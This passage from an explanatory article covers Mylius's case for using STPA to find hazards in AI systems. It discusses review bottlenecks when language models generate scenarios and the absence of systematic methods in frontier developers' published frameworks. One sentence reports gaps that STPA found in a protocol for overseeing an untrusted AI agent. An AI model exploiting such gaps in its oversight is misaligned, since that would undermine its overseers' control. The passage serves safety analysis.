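Language models might reduce the human effort required by doing some of the analysis. Mylius argues that STPA suits them better than an open-ended discussion of risks, because it consists of small, well-defined tasks and records how each result depends on earlier ones, so a person can check the reasoning. He also cites Graydon and Lehman's 2025 review of proposals to have language models write or assess safety arguments. They concluded that such uses should be considered experimental until further research shows they are valid.

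A language model can generate scenarios faster than engineers can review them. If a model produces 500 scenarios in ten minutes and an engineer needs five minutes to judge each one, the review takes more than 40 hours, longer than the whole analysis of road closures at Google Maps. Engineers who skim the list to save time may approve scenarios that make no sense for the product, or fail to notice that an important one is missing.

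The tool also becomes a system with hazards of its own, as *Who Analyses the Analyser?* showed. And if two teams use the same model, their lists will overlap partly because the model tends to give the same answers. The fish-counting estimate of how much remains to be found would then be too low, because both teams would have missed the same things.

### What frontier developers publish

Companies that develop the most advanced models publish safety frameworks that define dangerous capability levels and the precautions the companies will take when a model reaches them. Mylius looked at how the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI describe the search for hazards. They mention workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but he found no description of a systematic method. International risk management guidelines recommend identifying risks systematically.

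Mylius's September 2025 paper cites versions of the frameworks from 2024 and 2025. The companies revise these documents, so the finding applies to those versions. It also covers only what the companies publish, and a developer could well use a structured method without describing it. By his account, Google DeepMind's framework described nothing similar to STPA for the risks of its models, even though Google's reliability engineers had been using STPA since 2020 and were giving talks about it.

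Mylius argues that without some systematic method, it is hard for anyone, including the developer, to check whether the developer's experts have overlooked hazards that matter. He doesn't claim that STPA is the only method that could find more. He also tried STPA on a published protocol for overseeing an AI agent that its developer does not trust, and identified possible causes of harm that the accompanying safety argument had not spelled out.

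For a company with no structured method, Mylius recommends a small trial. One or two people would analyse a single threat with STPA, compare their results with the hazards the company already knows about, and record the hours spent. The trial would need few resources, but it would favour STPA, because almost any new analysis will find something missing from an existing list. The company could correct for that by having a second team spend the same number of hours on the same threat using the company's usual approach.
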